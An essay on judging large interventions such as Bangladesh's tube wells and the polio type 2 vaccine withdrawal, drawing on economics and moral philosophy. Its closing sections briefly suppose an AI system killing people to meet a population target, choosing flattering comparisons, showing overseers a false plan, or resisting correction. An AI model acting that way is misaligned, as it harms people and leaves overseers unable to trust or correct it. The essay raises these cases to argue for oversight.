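People who disagree about whether a campaign was a success are often answering different questions. Some ask whether the world ended up better than it would otherwise have been. Others ask whether the people in charge decided reasonably given what they knew, or whether they watched for harm afterwards and repaired it. An answer to one question doesn't settle the others, because a campaign's results don't always reflect how carefully it was planned.

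### Three judgements on two cases

For most families in rural Bangladesh, a tube well was a clear improvement on a pond, since about 73% of shallow wells were within the national arsenic limit of 50 µg/L. Even some of the contaminated wells may have prevented more deaths than they caused. Families in Barisal who had a reason to give up a contaminated well lost about five more children per 100 births than their neighbours did. The estimated cancer risk is about one in 100 at 50 µg/L and one in ten at 500 µg/L. If the risk rises in proportion to the arsenic, the cancers would equal the children's deaths at about 250 µg/L. The true level is probably lower, because this estimate leaves out the other fatal diseases arsenic causes. The Barisal figure is also imprecise.

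Whether sinking the wells was reasonable depends on the date. In the 1970s children were dying of diarrhoea and nobody had reported arsenic in the region, so it made sense to start, although testing a few dozen wells would have been cheap. By 1987 doctors in Calcutta had seen arsenic poisoning in patients from Bangladesh, and sinking more untested wells was much harder to defend. Monitoring was poor throughout, and the officials who tried to repair the damage gave too little thought to what families would drink instead.

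The withdrawal of the type 2 polio vaccine gets almost the opposite verdicts. Its outcome was probably bad, since keeping type 2 in the vaccine would probably have paralysed far fewer people. The decision is debatable, because there were good reasons to remove the strain, but GPEI went ahead knowing it had too little injected vaccine. GPEI watched for outbreaks and its partners developed a safer vaccine, but the response was too slow and too small.

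If Nigeria and the Congo had stopped their outbreaks as quickly as Pakistan did, people would probably remember the switch as a triumph, even though GPEI would have made the same decision on the same information. Philosophers call this moral luck. An organisation that judges planners only by results will reward some lucky gambles and punish some sensible choices.

### Better than what?

Each verdict on an outcome also depends on what people compare it with.

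| Compared with | Tube wells | Withdrawal of the type 2 vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Better than ponds for most families, perhaps worse for those with the most arsenic | Probably worse than keeping type 2 in the vaccine |
| A slower one | Unclear, with fewer people poisoned but more children dead of diarrhoea | Possibly worse, since a delay would have allowed time to get more injected vaccine |
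| The best available alternative | Clearly worse than tested wells | Clearly worse than a withdrawal with fast, wide responses to outbreaks |

Comparing a programme with no intervention shows whether it was worth having. Comparing it with the best alternative is a better test of how well its managers did, but only if they could have afforded that alternative. With $1 million, they could have sunk 5,000 shallow wells at $200 each, of which about 1,350 would have had too much arsenic, or 1,250 deep wells at $800 each. Sinking only deep wells would have avoided nearly all the poisoning but left most of the families that the shallow wells would have served drinking from ponds. Testing the shallow wells and closing the bad ones would have left about 3,650 usable wells, almost three times the number of deep wells, before accounting for the cost of the tests.

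The judgment also depends on the period the comparison covers. In the dispute over DDT and infant deaths, the estimated harm cancelled the benefit only because the comparison stopped at a child's first birthday. Designers of an impact penalty make a similar choice when they pick a baseline, and that choice can determine the result before they measure any effects.

### Did longer lives make countries richer?

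Any successful campaign against a deadly disease will cause population growth, at least for a time. Demographers can count the extra people, but economists have argued for two decades about whether the growth made countries richer or poorer.

Healthy countries tend to be rich, but wealth also improves health, so a simple comparison can't show which causes which. In *Disease and Development*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2007) looked for improvements in health that had little to do with a country's own economy. From the 1940s, penicillin, streptomycin, DDT and other inventions spread around the world. Countries where tuberculosis, pneumonia and malaria killed many people stood to gain more than countries where those diseases were rare. Acemoglu and Johnson used death rates from 15 diseases in about 1940, and the dates of the new treatments, to predict how much each of 47 countries would gain. The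 predictions matched the rise in life expectancy after 1940 but not the changes before it, which suggests that they did not just reflect an older trend.

They found that a 1% increase in life expectancy led to about 1.7% more people by 1980 but only about 0.3% more output, a figure too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Income per person therefore fell by about 1.3%. By that estimate, a country whose life expectancy rose by 10% would have had about 12% less income per person than without the rise.

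Their explanation is crowding. More people had to share the same land and, for a while, the same machines and buildings. In their model, the percentage change in income per person for each 1% of extra life expectancy is:

a × g − (1 − a) × n

Here a is labour's share in production, g is the gain in each worker's productivity from better health, and n is population growth. With a at one third and n at 1.7, crowding alone lowers income by about 1.1%, which is close to the estimate.

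The model fits less well over 60 years. By then countries should have built more machines and buildings, and the model's crowding effect shrinks to about 1%, but the estimated loss grew to 1.5%. Taken literally, the gap means that better health made workers less productive. It is within the margin of error, but it could also mean that something else was holding these countries back.

Bloom, Canning and Fink (2013) argue in *Disease and Development Revisited* that poor health before the new medicines arrived could have slowed later economic growth. Countries with poor health in 1940 had the most to gain from the medicines, but they also had a generation of workers who had been sick as children. Those workers may have learned and earned less for decades, whatever happened to life expectancy afterwards. When Bloom and colleagues included life expectancy in 1940 in a simple regression, the link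 between longer lives and growth turned positive.

That doesn't prove that longer lives made countries richer. A country's life expectancy in 1940 predicts its later gain almost perfectly, with a correlation of −0.97, so the data can barely be used to separate the effects of the two. Once Bloom and colleagues allowed for health in 1940, the predictions based on disease and treatment dates added almost no information about which countries would gain. They acknowledged that their positive result might reflect schooling or some other advantage of healthy countries.

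Acemoglu and Johnson (2014), in *Disease and Development*, answered by using life expectancy in 1900 instead, which overlaps less with the later gains. The estimated loss of income for each 1% of extra life expectancy fell from 1.3% to 0.1% for the period up to 1980, and from 1.4% to 0.9% for the period up to 2000. They correctly stressed that none of their estimates showed a gain in income, but the drop for 1980 also shows how fragile the original result was.

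### Sickness and death

Evidence from individual workers is more encouraging. Bleakley (2008), in *Malaria Eradication in the Americas*, studied campaigns in the southern United States in the 1920s and in Brazil, Colombia and Mexico in the 1950s, the latter as part of WHO's eradication programme. In areas where malaria had been common, Bleakley compared the incomes of people who were already adults when a campaign began with those of people born later, who mostly grew up without the disease. The study used areas with little malaria to account for nationwide changes.

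Incomes in the most malarious areas rose relative to those in the least malarious areas, by about 12% in the United States and up to 40% in Latin America. The change came with the generation that the campaigns had protected in childhood. Malaria partly returned to Latin America two decades later, so even a campaign that fails to eradicate a disease can have large benefits.

Both sets of findings can be right. Bleakley compared places within a country, so crowding that affected the whole country equally would not show up. *Disease and Development* (Bleakley 2006), which comments on an early version of the 2007 paper, also distinguishes diseases that mainly kill from those that mainly make people ill. Preventing deaths adds people, while preventing childhood illness makes the same people better at learning and working. In Colombia, which had both kinds of malaria, getting rid of the milder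 *vivax* form raised schooling and incomes, but getting rid of the deadlier *falciparum* form did not.

Delay is a weaker explanation. Children protected in the late 1950s were only a small part of the workforce by 1980, and the full gain would not have arrived until about 2010. But Bleakley doubted that this explained much, because Acemoglu and Johnson's estimates showed no sign of recovery after 40 years.

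The effect also seems to depend on birth rates. VoxEU's *Disease and development* describes work by the economists Cervellati and Sunde, who used the same data but separated countries where birth rates had begun to fall by 1940 from those where they had not. Longer lives raised income per person in the countries with falling birth rates. The effect was negative in the others, though often too uncertain to distinguish from zero. *Medical innovation, life expectancy, and economic growth* (Kuhn, Minniti and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern for new medicines. They did nothing for growth in poor countries, helped at middle stages of development, and helped less once people already lived long lives.

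*Malaria eradication* summarises an older model of malaria control in Sri Lanka, in which output rose in the first decade but population later overtook it. So a planner in 1955 who asked whether ending malaria would make people richer could have got a different answer for each country and decade.

Even if we knew the answer for certain, we would not know whether the change was good. Imagine a village where 100 people earn $1,000 each. Ten children survive who would otherwise have died, and as adults they earn $500 each. Average income falls by about 4.5%, although nobody is poorer and ten more people are alive. Crowding can also make the others poorer, but the average alone can't show whether it has. Acemoglu and Johnson themselves say that the health improvements were a great benefit and were not designed to raise output per person.

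The children who survived clearly benefited. It is much less clear how to count their descendants, because philosophers disagree about whether creating an additional good life makes the world better. Better measurement could narrow the dispute about income, but it can't settle the dispute about additional lives.

### Harm to people who did not benefit or agree

A total of benefits and harms also doesn't show who was harmed. Punjab's planting law saved groundwater for Punjab but sent more smoke to Delhi. Many of the children paralysed by vaccine-derived polio had never received the vaccine, and nobody had asked their parents whether they would accept the risk.

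The philosopher John Rawls objected in 1971 that adding up gains and losses across a population treats the population as one person. Someone can reasonably put up with a dentist's drill to avoid toothache later, but hurting one person to make someone else feel better is harder to justify.

One practical test is whether each person would have had good reason to accept the risk before anyone knew who would be harmed. Requiring everyone's actual consent would let a single refusal stop any vaccination campaign. Smallpox vaccination clearly passes the test wherever the disease was common, because the vaccine was far less dangerous than the disease. The live polio vaccine is less clear-cut, because an unvaccinated child could catch a dangerous virus from it but was also safer because other children were immune. Punjab's law probably fails, since people in Delhi were exposed to the smoke but got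 very little of the water.

Compensation can make up for some of the harm. Binod Sutradhar lost his case over the arsenic in Bangladesh because the British Geological Survey had owed him no duty. But compensation doesn't have to depend on fault. Several countries pay people injured by recommended vaccines without requiring proof of negligence, which spreads the cost of a public benefit across the public.

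### Harm foreseen but not intended

Planners often know that a good programme will hurt some people. The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, sets conditions for when such harm is acceptable. The act must not be wrong in itself, and the person must intend only the good effect. The harm must not be the means of achieving the good, and the good must be large enough to justify the harm. Many versions also require the person to minimise the harm.

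A health minister who approves smallpox vaccination expects the vaccine to kill a few people, but the campaign would work just as well if nobody died. By contrast, an AI system that kills people to return the population to its old level needs the deaths for its plan to succeed. The doctrine of double effect can permit the vaccination but forbids the killings, even if both caused the same number of deaths.

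The main objection is that intention seems irrelevant to whether an act is permissible. Suppose two doctors give dying patients the same dose of morphine, which relieves pain but may shorten life. One wants to ease the pain, and the other wants to inherit the patient's money. It would be odd to say that a patient may have the injection only from the kinder doctor. Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon concluded that intentions matter to the doctor's character but not to whether the injection is permissible.

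Defenders can answer that intention affects what someone does next. If the first dose eases the pain but the patient survives, the greedy doctor has a reason to give a second. This doesn't show that the first injection was wrong, but it is a good reason to care about the aims of anyone who will keep acting without supervision.

### When nobody can see far enough ahead

Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, gives the standard statement of objective consequentialism, which is that a morally right action is one that has the best consequences, including those centuries away. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that this makes the theory useless as a guide. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman, who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Every life saved changes who meets whom and which children are born, and these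 changes spread down the generations. The foreseeable effects are a tiny part of the total. If the total decides what is right, nobody has any idea what is right, and Lenman thought a moral theory has to give people more guidance than this.

Smallpox eradication must have led to the births of an enormous number of people different from those who would otherwise have been born. If Lenman is right, the millions of lives eradication saved are too small a part of its effects to show that it was the right thing to do.

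*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) gives a partial answer. In what Greaves calls simple cases, there is no reason to expect the unknown effects to be good rather than bad. A child someone saves might become the next Hitler, but might also become the next Norman Borlaug (Todd, *Cluelessness*, 2021). Suppose an action does 100 units of good now and is equally likely to do a million units of good or a million units of harm later. The later effects cancel on average, so the expected value is still 100.

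Complex cases are harder because people have particular reasons to expect good effects, other reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. If the chance of the good result could be anywhere from 49% to 51%, the expected later effect could range from a loss of 20,000 units to a gain of 20,000, and the 100 units hardly matter. Population growth is a good example, because economists have serious arguments on both sides. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails even for the simple cases, which would make the problem worse.

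*Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) replies to Lenman that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if nobody can trace the results of each act. That seems right for acts with a long record, such as treating sick children. The argument helps less with an act that nobody has tried before, or one whose most important effects would take centuries to appear.

Others deny that cluelessness is a special problem for consequentialism. *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* (Dorsey 2012) compares cluelessness to general doubts about whether anyone can know anything, which few people treat as proof that there is no real world. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* argues that distant consequences would still matter even if nobody could discover them. Greaves notes that any plausible moral theory gives some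 weight to consequences, so other theories have the same difficulty.

Doing nothing also has unknown distant effects. Leaving smallpox alone, for example, would also have changed who was born for centuries. Not knowing the distant effects is therefore no reason to prefer inaction. Planners can still justify a large act by its foreseeable benefits and by the record of similar acts, but they can't claim to know that it will be best in the very long run.

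### What to ask of an AI system and its operators

Operators who judge an AI system by outcomes need to choose what to compare its results with before it starts, or else the system, or the company selling it, can pick the most flattering comparison afterwards. The comparisons should include a slower plan and the best plan that the same money could buy. The results should show who gains and who loses as well as the total. Operators also have to decide how the system should count population growth. If they told it to maximise average income, it could treat the survival of poor children as a loss, because they would lower the average.

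To judge the decision fairly, people need a dated record of what the system forecast, which alternatives it rejected and which checks it skipped. An AI system has less excuse for ignorance than the well drillers of the 1970s had. In seconds, a capable system could find the WHO guideline that lists arsenic as a hazard, and it could then recommend testing a few wells. If its operators ignored that warning, they would be responsible for the failure.

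The operators need lasting funds and independent checks for monitoring and repair, as on any large project. The system should report harms even when they count against it, and should not resist correction.

The doctrine of double effect suggests that operators could test a plan by removing the harm and seeing whether the plan still works, which doesn't require knowing the system's intentions. Vaccination would still work without the vaccine deaths, but a plan to hold the population steady by killing people would not work without the killings. The test requires operators to see the real plan, and a system hiding its reasons could show them a false one.

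People have to handle consent and compensation, since an AI system has no standing to accept a risk for a village and no money to pay for damage. Before an AI project begins, a government could name who has to look for unexpected harm and who will pay for it, to avoid another gap like the one in Bangladesh.
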